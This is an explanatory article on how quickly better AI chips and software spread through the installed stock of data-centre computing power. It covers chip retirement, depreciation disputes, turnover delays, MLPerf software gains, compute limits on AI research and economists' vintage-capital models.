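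But switching off old chips to make room for new ones offsets much of the gain in computing capacity. Each Blackwell adds 2.5 H100-equivalents, but the owner has to switch off about 1.4 H100s to free enough power for it, so the net gain is only about 1.1. At a site with spare power, the same Blackwell would add the full 2.5. A company that can't get as many Blackwells as it wants would therefore do better to put them in a new building and leave the H100s running.

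Early replacement makes sense mainly when electricity is harder to get than chips, which Wei says was not yet the case at the start of 2026.

Chip performance has improved much faster than power use has grown, which makes replacement steadily more attractive at a full site. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that, among chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, performance doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while power use doubled only about every 16 years. Power use has risen faster recently, from 400 watts for an A100 to 700 for an H100 and 1,200 for a B200, not counting the rest of the server. Even so, each of these chips does more work per watt than the one before.

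A chip that leaves one data centre may go to another. The owner can move it to a site with cheap or unused power, or sell it to a smaller company. A sold chip leaves the seller's fleet but remains in the world's stock.

### How often chips fail

Chips also break down, but the evidence suggests that most last for years. Epoch AI drew on two sets of records. Ostrouchov and colleagues followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found one failure per GPU every 2.9 years on average. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure per GPU every nine years.

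These figures probably understate how long chips last, since technicians can often restart or repair a chip after a failure. But Meta's record covers less than two months on fairly new chips, so it can't show what happens when H100s reach their fifth or sixth year.

Epoch AI chose an average life of five years, roughly the midpoint between the two results. Assuming three or nine years instead changed the total somewhat but left the estimated growth rate at 2.3-fold a year. Chips old enough to fail come from years when sales were much smaller, so losing them makes little difference.

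### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies usually spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to a company's expenses if the company assumes a life of six years, and $10,000 if it assumes three. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profits in the early years.

The choice matters most at a few very large companies, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to an article in *The Economist* cited in *Obsolescence* (Babbage, 2025), such companies typically assume in their accounts that a chip will stay in use for four to six years, while others consider two to three years more realistic. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because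 AI technology was changing so quickly, but Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half.

Critics can point to how fast older chips lose value. Epoch AI assumed that prices fall by 30% a year, based on reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. At that rate, a $30,000 chip is worth about $10,000 after three years. A company that assumes a six-year life would overstate its value at $15,000, while one that assumes four years would understate it at $7,500. The critics therefore have a reasonable case against the longest lives, but this rate doesn't support a life of two years.

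The price evidence is also mixed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's price for new Hopper chips fell only 17%, from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. Some of those chips were H200s, which have more memory and cost more, so the price of an H100 probably fell further. The rise in rental prices in 2026 also favours the cloud companies, though it could reverse if chip supply catches up with demand.

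Researchers are still using six-year-old chips. Air Street Press tracks which chips AI papers mention and projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 for 2026, almost the same as the year before. The H100 and H200 have 9,823, and Blackwell chips have 902. Mentions of the V100, which came out in 2017, are down by 34%. These counts show that A100s are still useful to some users long after a three-year accounting life, but they can't show how long cloud companies keep their chips, because papers appear months after the experiments and universities tend to have older equipment than AI companies.

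If the critics are right, the cloud companies will have to report lower profits, but this would not take any existing chips out of service. It could slow purchases of new chips, and therefore their production, if investors became less willing to pay for them.

### How much computing power retirement removes

Even if chips have short lives, few are old enough to retire. The table assumes every chip leaves service after the same number of years, and compares the chips that would leave during 2026 with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the start of that year.

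| Life of each chip | Year of sale | H100-equivalents leaving in 2026 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2024 | 5.3 million | 27% |
| 3 years | 2023 | 1.3 million | 6% |
| 5 years | 2021 | 0.2 million (Nvidia only) | 1% |

Whether chips last three years or five matters a great deal to a company's profits, but it changes the retirement rate only from about 6% to about 1%. Retirement becomes a large factor only if chips last two years. The chips from 2024 were mostly H100s, and Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 suggests that such chips are still valuable. Even with a two-year life, new production in 2026 would add about six times as much computing power as retirement removes, assuming the stock grows 2.6-fold over the year.

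The retirement rate is this low only because sales have grown so quickly. If chipmakers sold the same amount of computing power every year and each chip lasted six years, about a sixth of the stock would leave service each year, or a third if each chip lasted three years.

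## How is the delay calculated?

The turnover delay depends on how fast the stock of chips grows and how fast old chips leave it. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, half the benefit of a better chip arrives about six months after the first deliveries. If production is flat, half the benefit takes about three and a half years to arrive. Both delays are calculated from a simple equation, not measured.

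### The stock equation

The installed base grows when new chips arrive and shrinks when old ones leave:

dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Installed base | H100-equivalents |
| dQ/dt | Rate at which the installed base changes | H100-equivalents per year |
| I | Spending on new chips | Dollars per year |
| H | Computing power that a dollar buys | H100-equivalents per dollar |
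| δ (delta) | Retirement rate | Share of the stock per year |

New production is I × H, and the computing power that leaves service is δ × Q. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $1 billion bought about 38,000 H100s, or enough Blackwells to do the work of 68,000 H100s. A company that switched its orders from H100s to Blackwells and spent the same amount therefore raised H, and the computing power it added each year, by about three-quarters.

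H depends on a chip's price as well as its speed. If a new chip is twice as fast but costs 50% more, H rises by only a third. When factories limit production more than budgets do, the number of chips made times the computing power of each can replace I × H. The results below hold either way.

### Adding software

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, extends the equation to effective compute. Call effective compute C and software efficiency S, so that C = Q × S. Then:

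dC/dt = (growth rate of S) × C − δ × C + I × H × S

The growth rate of S multiplies the whole stock, C, while H appears only in I × H × S, the effective compute of newly bought chips.

Users of the model can change its settings. These are the defaults that matter for the delay:

| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H at the start of 2025 | 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a year per dollar | An H100 at about $40,000 |
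| Growth of H | 27.5% a year at first | Past improvement in hardware |
| Spending on new computing hardware | $200 billion a year | Spending by major AI companies in 2024 |
| Depreciation | 30% a year | GPU failures in the Titan supercomputer |
| Exponent for the cost of rapid expansion | 4 | A judgement that chip supply is hard to expand |
| Timescale for expansion | 2 years | 1.6 to 2.2 years to build a chip factory and start production |

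Research drives the growth of H. With the default settings, doubling the research budget raises H's growth rate by about 10%. Each doubling of H lowers the growth rate by about 5%, because improvements become harder to find. Growth also slows as H approaches an assumed physical limit, 100,000 times its 2025 level. More computing power raises economic output, which pays for more research.

*GATE* has a turnover delay but no pipeline delay. An improvement in H applies to new purchases immediately, with no wait for masks, wafers or installation. The model represents the time needed to build factories only as a cost of expanding quickly.

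Epoch AI warns that the model is more useful for general patterns than for exact numbers, and that its results are not Epoch's forecasts. Two of the model's defaults, the depreciation rate and the cost of expansion, look doubtful for AI chips.

### Is 30% depreciation too high?

The 30% comes from the Titan records, which show about one failure per GPU every three years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting equipment failures, used a cleaned version of the same records and counted only each GPU's first failure. In that version, 4,220 of the 19,319 GPUs, or about 22%, failed at least once. If the records cover three to six years for the average GPU, only about 4% to 8% failed each year.

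*GATE* also gives obsolescence as a reason for the high rate. But Q measures computing power, which an obsolete chip still supplies until its owner switches it off.

The calculations below use a retirement rate of 20% a year, or an average life of five years. This rate is well above the present one, but realistic for a stock of chips that has stopped growing.

### The cost of expanding quickly

In *GATE*, each unit of computing power costs more when buyers add to the stock quickly. If x is the computing power added per year divided by the stock, the average cost is the normal price multiplied by

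((1 + 2x)<sup>4</sup> − 1) ÷ 8x

The 2 is the timescale in years and the 4 is the exponent. Adding 20% of the stock per year costs about 1.8 times the normal price, and adding 50% costs 3.75 times the normal price. At the pace of recent years, with the stock growing 3.3-fold a year and a fifth of it retiring, the price is about 18 times normal.

Nothing like that has happened. In 2025 the stock of AI chips roughly tripled, yet Epoch AI found that a dollar bought 91% more performance than in 2024. The default costs therefore seem much too steep for AI chips, at least so far.

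The formula also treats a better chip as if it were an expansion of the industry. A design that doubles the power of each chip needs no extra factories, but the formula still adds a cost for the extra computing power. At the recent pace of growth, doubling H while spending stays the same would raise new production by only about a quarter at first. The calculations below leave this cost out, so doubling H doubles new production.

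They also leave out the model's limit on waste heat from computing. With the default settings, that limit is hundreds of millions of times the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

### If chips suddenly became twice as good

Suppose the stock has been growing at a steady rate g, and one day H doubles. Spending continues as before, and the better chips go on sale immediately.

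The growth rate g is continuous, so the stock multiplies by e<sup>g</sup> each year. Growth of 3.3-fold a year gives g = ln 3.3, or about 1.19. New production must replace retired chips and supply the growth, so before the improvement it equals (g + δ) × Q. The sum g + δ is the turnover rate at a single moment. It is lower than the 190% for 2025 because that figure divides a whole year's production by the stock at the start of the year, before most of the growth.

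Now compare the stock with what it would have been without the improvement. Call that the old path. The chips already in service gradually retire while the old path keeps growing, so after t years they equal only e<sup>−(g+δ)t</sup> of the old path. On the old path, newer purchases would have supplied the rest, 1 − e<sup>−(g+δ)t</sup>. Each dollar now buys twice as much, so they supply double that amount. Adding the old and new chips together gives

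stock ÷ old path = e<sup>−(g+δ)t</sup> + 2 × (1 − e<sup>−(g+δ)t</sup>) = 2 − e<sup>−(g+δ)t</sup>

The ratio is 1 on the day of the improvement and approaches 2 as the old chips become insignificant. It reaches 1.5, half the eventual gain, when

t = ln 2 ÷ (g + δ)

If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and 20% of chips are retired annually, the half-gain time is 0.69 ÷ 1.39, or about six months. If the stock stays constant because production only replaces retired chips, the half-gain time is 0.69 ÷ 0.2, or about three and a half years.

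The new chips supply half of the total computing power after three and a half months in the boom and after two years with flat production. By the time half the gain has arrived, they supply two-thirds. The gain then grows more slowly, reaching 90% of its full size after about 20 months in the boom and eleven and a half years with flat production.

### Growth matters more than retirement

The table gives the half-gain time for other growth and retirement rates. The 2.6-fold row matches the latest growth figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

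| Growth of the stock | 5% retirement | 20% retirement | 30% retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 8 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 18 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| None | 14 years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years |

When production is growing fast, retiring 30% of chips a year instead of 5% changes the delay by less than two months, so the doubts about Titan's failure records hardly matter. With no growth, the retirement rate determines the delay, because the share of new chips can rise only as old ones are retired. The 14-year figure is an extreme case, since retiring 5% of a constant stock each year means chips last 20 years on average.

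When more old chips are retired, new chips reach a large share of the stock sooner, partly because fewer old ones remain. The shorter delay therefore doesn't make the extra retirement a benefit.

The equation assumes that the same share of chips retires each year, whatever their age. In practice, most owners keep a chip for several years and then switch it off. If every chip ran for exactly five years, half the gain would arrive after seven months in the boom and after two and a half years with flat production. That gap would be narrower than the one the equation gives, but still large.

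### Buyers do not all switch on the same day

If buyers moved steadily from the old design to the new one over nine months, half the gain would arrive after about 11 months in the boom instead of six. With flat production, it would arrive after about 3.8 years instead of 3.5. In both cases, the gradual switch adds roughly half its length to the delay.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide a rough check on this calculation. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a chip with 1.8 times the computing power per dollar would supply half of the total after about five months if every buyer switched immediately. Blackwell took about nine months. Nvidia still sold large numbers of its older Hopper chips during the first six, which probably explains most of the difference.

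### When a boom ends

AI spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for very long. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. If it grew by 70% a year, the recent rate at the largest cloud companies, it would reach about $14 trillion in five years. That is about an eighth of the $110 trillion that *GATE* uses for the world's yearly output.

If production stopped growing, the turnover delay would rise gradually to three and a half years. At the end of a boom, yearly production is very large compared with the stock, and the stock takes years to catch up.

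Suppose the stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year and production then stays at its latest level. With 20% retirement, the stock would continue to grow until it was almost seven times as large. The half-gain time for a chip improvement would depend on when the improvement arrived:

| Arrival of the improvement | Turnover rate at that time | Half-gain time |
|---|---|---|
| As production levels off | 139% | 8 months |
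| 2 years later | 47% | 21 months |
| 5 years later | 29% | 2.6 years |
| After the stock has stopped growing | 20% | 3.5 years |

A chip improvement that arrived within a year or two of the end of the boom would therefore still spread fairly quickly. Long delays come later, when the data centres are full of chips from the years of high production and each new delivery is small by comparison.

### If chips keep getting better

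Chips usually improve through a series of gains, so the stock contains many vintages. To calculate how far the whole stock lags behind the newest chips, suppose spending grows at a rate n and H at a rate h. Both are continuous rates, like g.

New production is I × H, so it grows at n + h. After a while the stock grows at the same rate, and the stock equation gives

Q = I × H ÷ (n + h + δ)

Next, add up what the owners originally paid for the chips still in service. That total grows with spending and shrinks with retirement, so it equals I ÷ (n + δ). Dividing Q by it gives the average computing power per dollar in the stock. As a share of H, the figure for the newest chips, this is

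average quality = (n + δ) ÷ (n + h + δ)

With n = 0.88 and h = 0.31, spending grows 2.4-fold a year and a dollar buys 36% more computing power each year, so the stock grows 3.3-fold a year. At a 20% annual retirement rate, average quality is 1.08 ÷ 1.39, or 78% of the newest chips' quality. If spending is flat, the average falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.51, or 39%.

The 36% is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for recent progress, which goes up to 66% a year with a central estimate of 49%. It also matches Epoch AI's figure for long-run growth in the 16-bit speed of AI hardware, though that figure ignores price. The table also includes cases that use the central estimate. The last column expresses the gap in quality as time, meaning how long ago the newest chips were only as good as today's average.

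| Growth of spending | Improvement in H | Average quality | Time behind the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year | 36% a year | 78% | 10 months |
| 1.7-fold a year | 49% a year | 65% | 13 months |
| None | 36% a year | 39% | 3 years |
| None | 49% a year | 33% | 2 years 9 months |

If all these rates hold steady, the gap stays the same size, so the average chip improves as fast as the newest one. The turnover delay then reduces how much computing power is available at any given time, but not how fast it grows.

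Chips improve in jumps, but the formula still comes close to the result from actual sales. Across all chips sold from 2023 to 2025, the average dollar bought about 69% as much performance as a dollar spent in the last quarter of 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The formula gives the same percentage if spending grows 2.4-fold a year, H improves by 49% a year and no chips are retired. The exact match is partly luck, because spending grew much faster in 2023 than in 2025.

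### Adding the pipeline delay

All these times leave out the pipeline delay, which is about a year for a new design on an existing process:

| | Production booming | Production flat |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline delay | 12 months | 12 months |
| Turnover delay (half the gain) | 6 months | 42 months |
| Total | 1½ years | 4½ years |

The pipeline delay makes up two-thirds of the total delay during the boom but less than a quarter with flat production. If buyers also take nine months to switch to the new design, the total rises to almost two years during the boom and almost five years with flat production.

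Factories keep making the old design throughout the pipeline delay. In a boom, the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold during a one-year delay, and none of those chips use the better design. The new chips then have to outweigh a much larger stock than existed when the designers finished their work, though production has grown in proportion.

If chip quality improves at a steady rate h, a pipeline delay of L years leaves the newest chips in service with e<sup>−hL</sup> of the quality of the newest finished design. For a delay of one year and h = 0.31, that is about 73%. The average chip then has about 57% of the quality of that design in a booming stock (0.78 × 0.73) and about 29% in a flat stock.

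## Do software gains really apply at once?

Some software gains do apply almost at once, since faster code can reach every suitable chip within days. But many of the largest gains come from better ways of training AI models, and these take effect only after a company has trained a new model, which can take several months. The company can then copy that model onto its whole fleet of chips almost immediately. Software therefore often has something like a pipeline delay, but usually no turnover delay. The main exceptions are programs that need circuits found only in newer chips, because those programs can spread no faster than the chips do.

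### Days, weeks or months

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Software changes that don't alter the weights can take effect within days. One example is multi-token prediction, which Nvidia used in its April 2026 tests. When a chip serves a few users at high speed, it spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. The software uses the idle circuits to guess up to three further tokens and check them together, so each wait can yield several tokens instead of one.

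Developers can also improve the tools around a model, such as by letting it search the web or run the code it writes. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites an analysis of such tools, better prompts and short additional training. A single improvement often helped as much in a particular field as training the model with five times the computing power. Some of these methods make the model work longer on each task, so they use more chip time.

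Changes to the weights take longer. Developers usually train a leading model in two phases. Pretraining, which gives the model most of its abilities, occupies large data centres for several months. Fine-tuning, which then adjusts the model's behaviour or strengthens particular skills, is much shorter, although developers now rely on it more and spend longer on it than they used to.

A better pretraining method doesn't improve a model that has already been trained, just as a better chip design doesn't improve chips that have already been made. But a company needs to train the new model only once, while a chipmaker has to manufacture every new chip separately. This is one reason some forecasts expect software to lead an acceleration in AI progress.

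Much of the recent progress in software probably required new training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. It attributes a large part of this decline to better training data, which a finished model can't use without further training.

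Developers could shorten their training runs. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run and improvements that make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software-driven acceleration but not prevent it. Shortening the run does sacrifice some capability, because a two-month run could use the full factor of 30 to improve the model.

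### Faster code on the same chips

MLPerf, a series of tests organised by the industry group MLCommons, provides some of the best evidence on software gains. Companies run the same AI models on their systems in successive rounds, so two results from one type of chip can show how much its software has improved. The tests include a server version, in which requests arrive at irregular times and users' waiting time is limited, and an offline version, in which all the work is supplied at once.

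| Chip and test | Period | Speed compared with the earlier round |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, DeepSeek-R1, server | September 2025 to April 2026 | 2.77 times |
| Nvidia GB300, DeepSeek-R1, offline | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.68 times |
| Nvidia GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, server | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.52 times |
| Nvidia GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, offline | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.21 times |
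| Intel Arc Pro B60, best result | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.18 times |
| Nvidia, best result | April to September 2026 | 1.6 times |

The Intel figure comes from The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, and the last row from HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

Another 2.77-fold gain is unlikely. In September 2025 the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, and the DeepSeek-R1 test were both new, so engineers had not had much time to tune the code. The chips ran the server test at only half their offline speed. By April they had reached 82% of it, and closing the rest of the gap would add only 22% unless the offline speed rose too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that code running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

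New chips brought gains of similar size. HardverFokusz.hu reports that in September 2026 Nvidia's Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300. In training tests published that November, Nvidia (2026) found that each Rubin chip did 1.4 to 2 times as much work as a GB300 chip. Half a year of software work can therefore match a new chip generation on some tasks but adds only about 20% on others.

Better software also adds to the benefit of new chips after launch. Nvidia reran three of its November training tests on Rubin with newer software, and they finished faster than in the official results. A comparison made at launch may therefore understate what a new design can eventually do.

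Code written for one kind of chip usually does little for another. The improvements to Nvidia's software, for example, don't speed up Google's TPUs unless Google's engineers write a TPU version. The gain also depends on the model and on how people use it, as the four GB300 results show.

### Finding improvements takes computing power

Engineers often can't tell from theory whether a change will improve a model, so they train small models with and without it, then try the most promising changes at larger sizes. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

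These tests use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing on the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

Software research depends on the same stock of chips as everything else AI companies do. If a lack of chips limits the number of experiments, new deliveries speed up software research and delays slow it down.

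### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Human and AI researchers can get more from a fixed number of chips. Forethought suggests they could find mistakes before an experiment starts, choose the most informative tests and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. They could also test more ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

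Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It measures how strongly companies change their mix of staff and computing power when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of computing power, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power eventually limits progress, however many researchers a company has.

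The first version of their model uses the total computing power available for research:

ln(research computing ÷ employees) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more research computing per employee. This suggests that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

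The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, by dividing its research computing by the computing used to train those models. The estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a calculation becomes half as expensive but a leading model needs ten times as many, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Over the period, the AI companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing rather than wages. If computing is measured in calculations, that share grew while computing got cheaper, which is what one would expect if it could replace labour. If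 it is measured in large experiments, the share grew even though computing got more expensive, which suggests that the companies couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also lacked data on research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed it always equalled a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments each company could run constant in their data, which could badly distort the second estimate.

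The first estimate also depends on how the cost of computing is measured. With an adjusted measure, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. With only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all the checks.

The exact value matters a great deal when it is below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the same type of formula with σ at about 0.83. Unlimited AI researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times if the amount of computing power stayed fixed. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula, the limit is

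maximum speed-up = 2<sup>σ ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>

| σ | Maximum speed-up with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.89 | About 300 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.89 would therefore hardly hold back software research, while one near zero would tie it closely to the supply of chips.

Better software might ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Forethought notes that if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments of that size. This helps less in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because companies can also use more efficient training to build larger leading models. If useful experiments have to grow with those models, a company with a fixed number of chips can't run more experiments than before.

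The question is still open. Cunningham's 2026 paper, co-written with Whitfill and Wu among others, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published in October, also leaves a full account of computing power's role in research to future work.

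### Software that needs newer chips

Engineers can speed up a model by storing its weights as shorter numbers, which also take up less memory. In September 2025, Nvidia reported MLPerf results for DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama models that its software had converted to a 4-bit format. Blackwell chips have circuits that multiply these 4-bit numbers directly. Hopper chips can store weights in 4 bits to save memory, but they have to convert the weights to a longer format before multiplying, so they don't multiply any faster.

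Software that needs a new hardware feature can spread only as fast as the chips that have it. Hopper was Nvidia's first generation of data-centre chips with circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Anyone could copy software that relied on these circuits, but it could run on only about a third of the stock of Nvidia chips at the end of 2023 and about three-quarters a year later.

By October 2025 Blackwell made up 56% of Nvidia's installed computing power, or about a third of the world's, so a method that needed its 4-bit circuits could run on no more than that share. If Nvidia's installed computing power grew 2.6-fold over the next year and all the new chips had such circuits, the share would have risen to about 83% of Nvidia's total, or half the world's. A better 4-bit method found now can spread quickly to all of those chips because they are already installed.

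The gains from some software depend on memory or on the connections between chips. DeepSeek-R1 contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Nvidia's software spreads the experts across the chips in a rack so that each chip loads fewer weights, but the chips then have to exchange data constantly. H100 owners can use the same method, but they gain less from it because a typical H100 server links only eight GPUs with very fast connections, while a GB300 rack links 72 at comparable speed.

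Training gains often combine software and hardware in the same way. *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, with the same number of chips. It attributes the gain to faster 4-bit calculation, more memory and a higher power limit. Software has to use the 4-bit format to benefit from the faster calculation, but the extra memory requires new hardware.

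Other software gains grow with the amount of computing power. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations, and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times as many. If the trend continued up to 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold, but that figure is very uncertain because the largest run in the experiment used only about 10<sup>18</sup>.

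If a training method works better in larger runs, part of its benefit arrives only when the developer gets more chips. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to software would then also depend on chip deliveries. This complicates the measure of effective compute, which treats computing power and software efficiency as independent.

### Hardware that helps existing chips

Owners can improve some of the equipment around a chip without replacing the chip. When thousands of chips train one model, they regularly stop to exchange results. If they spend 20% of their time waiting for data from other racks and a better network halves the wait, the same work takes 90% as long, so output rises by about 11%.

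A faster network helps less where the existing one is already good. In its November tests, Nvidia increased the number of Rubin chips working on one model from 256 to 1,024 and kept more than 97% of the ideal speed, so a faster network could have added very little. Owners can also upgrade only the switches and cables between racks, not a chip's own data connections.

Better cooling can speed up existing chips if they have been slowing down to avoid overheating. It can also free electricity for more chips. Suppose a data centre draws 130 megawatts to supply 100 megawatts to its computers, and better cooling cuts the total to 110. The original 130 megawatts could then supply about 18% more computing equipment. The existing chips would run no faster, but the owner could add new ones without a larger power connection.

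### What each improvement reaches, and when

The times below are approximate and start when the improvement is ready to use. For a new training method, that means the start of the training run. The figures for new chips assume that the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and that the new design doubles each chip's computing power.

| Improvement | Share of the installed base it reaches | Time |
|---|---|---|
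| Faster code for one type of chip | All chips of that type running the model; about a third of the world's computing power for Blackwell in October 2025 | Days |
| Better tools or prompts | All chips running the model | Days |
| Fine-tuning | All chips that can run the updated model | Weeks |
| New pretraining method | All chips that can run the new model | Three months or more, plus testing |
| Software that needs 4-bit circuits | About half the world's computing power in late 2026, on the estimate above | Days on chips with the circuits; other sites have to wait for new chips |
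| Better network or cooling | Only the sites that install it | Months at each site |
| New chip design on an existing node | No existing chips; the new chips supply half the total about 15 months after tape-out | About a year for the first chips, and 18 months for half the gain |
| New process node | No existing chips | Five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production |

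## What have economists found about progress that arrives only in new equipment?

Economists have studied embodied progress, which arrives only in new equipment, since the 1950s. They found that old equipment lowers an economy's output but doesn't slow its long-run growth, as long as technology improves at a constant rate. If progress keeps accelerating, the equipment in use falls further and further behind the newest, and the result no longer holds. For decades economists struggled to find much effect of embodied progress in the statistics, but by an influential 1997 estimate, it accounted for about 60% of postwar growth in American output per hour of work.

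### Solow's vintage model

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow analyzed why US output per hour of work had doubled between 1909 and 1949. He attributed seven-eighths of the rise to technical progress, in a very broad sense, and only one-eighth to workers having more equipment and buildings. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow recalled his surprise that investment seemed to matter so little.

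Solow's 1957 method treated all progress as disembodied, meaning that it helps old and new machines equally, as a better way of organising work might. But a factory can't benefit from computer-controlled machine tools until it buys some, an example Solow (2001) gives in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*. In 1958 he wrote a second model, published in 1960, in which all new technology arrives only in new equipment.

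In the 1960 model, each year's machines form a vintage. They carry the technology of the year in which they were built and never improve. To add up machines of different ages, Solow weighted each one by its quality, so a machine twice as good counts as two. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, write the growth of the total as

dK/dt = q × i − δ × K

K is the quality-adjusted stock of equipment, i is investment, q is the quality a dollar buys, and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. The stock equation for AI chips has the same form, with H, the computing power per dollar, in place of q. If investment stops, a rise in q has no effect.

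### Why long-run growth doesn't depend on embodiment

Phelps (1962), in *The New View of Investment*, combined embodied and disembodied progress in one model. Suppose that output depends on equipment K and labour L:

output = A × K<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1−α</sup>

A is disembodied technology, which grows at a constant rate a. Equipment quality q grows at a constant rate μ (mu), and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of equipment. If people always invest the same share of output, the stock K eventually grows at g + μ, where g is the growth rate of output. With a constant labour force, this gives

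g = a + α × (g + μ), so g = (a + αμ) ÷ (1 − α)

Long-run growth depends only on the combined rate a + αμ. If α = 0.3, output grows by 2% a year with either disembodied progress (a) of 1.4% a year or embodied progress (μ) of about 4.7% a year alone.

The reason is that the average age of equipment stays the same in steady growth. If the average machine is always seven years old, it has roughly the technology of seven years ago. When the newest machines improve by 4.7% in a year, the average machine does too, so it stays behind them by a constant proportion. The same would be true of AI chips if spending and chip quality both grew steadily.

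Embodiment does change how fast the economy adjusts. Suppose people start investing a larger share of their income. Output then closes the gap to its new path at a yearly rate of about

(1 − α) × (g + μ + δ)

If equipment wears out at 6% a year, half the gain arrives after about 12 years when all progress is disembodied, and after about 8 years when it is all embodied. Embodied progress makes each year's investment larger relative to the old stock, so past investment loses influence sooner. The chip calculation doesn't include the factor 1 − α because it took spending as given. In a whole economy, higher output leads to more investment, so the full gain takes longer to build up.

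### Denison's objection

Edward Denison, an economist who measured the sources of growth, thought it hardly mattered in practice whether progress arrives only in new equipment. In 1964, as Greenwood and Jovanovic recount, he dismissed the issue as having little bearing on American policy. He had calculated that making the country's capital a year newer on average would barely raise output.

His conclusion holds even with later, higher estimates of equipment quality. If equipment improves by 4% a year and accounts for 17% of income, making all of it one year newer raises output once, by about 0.7%. Spread over a decade, that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth.

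Solow acknowledged in 1987 that his model had not fitted the facts much better than the 1957 version, although common sense suggested it should. He later suggested that the effect might be hard to see in the statistics because the average age of equipment barely changes unless investment swings a lot. Owners can also retrofit some equipment cheaply, and people had told Solow that chemical engineers often design improvements so that they can be added to existing equipment.

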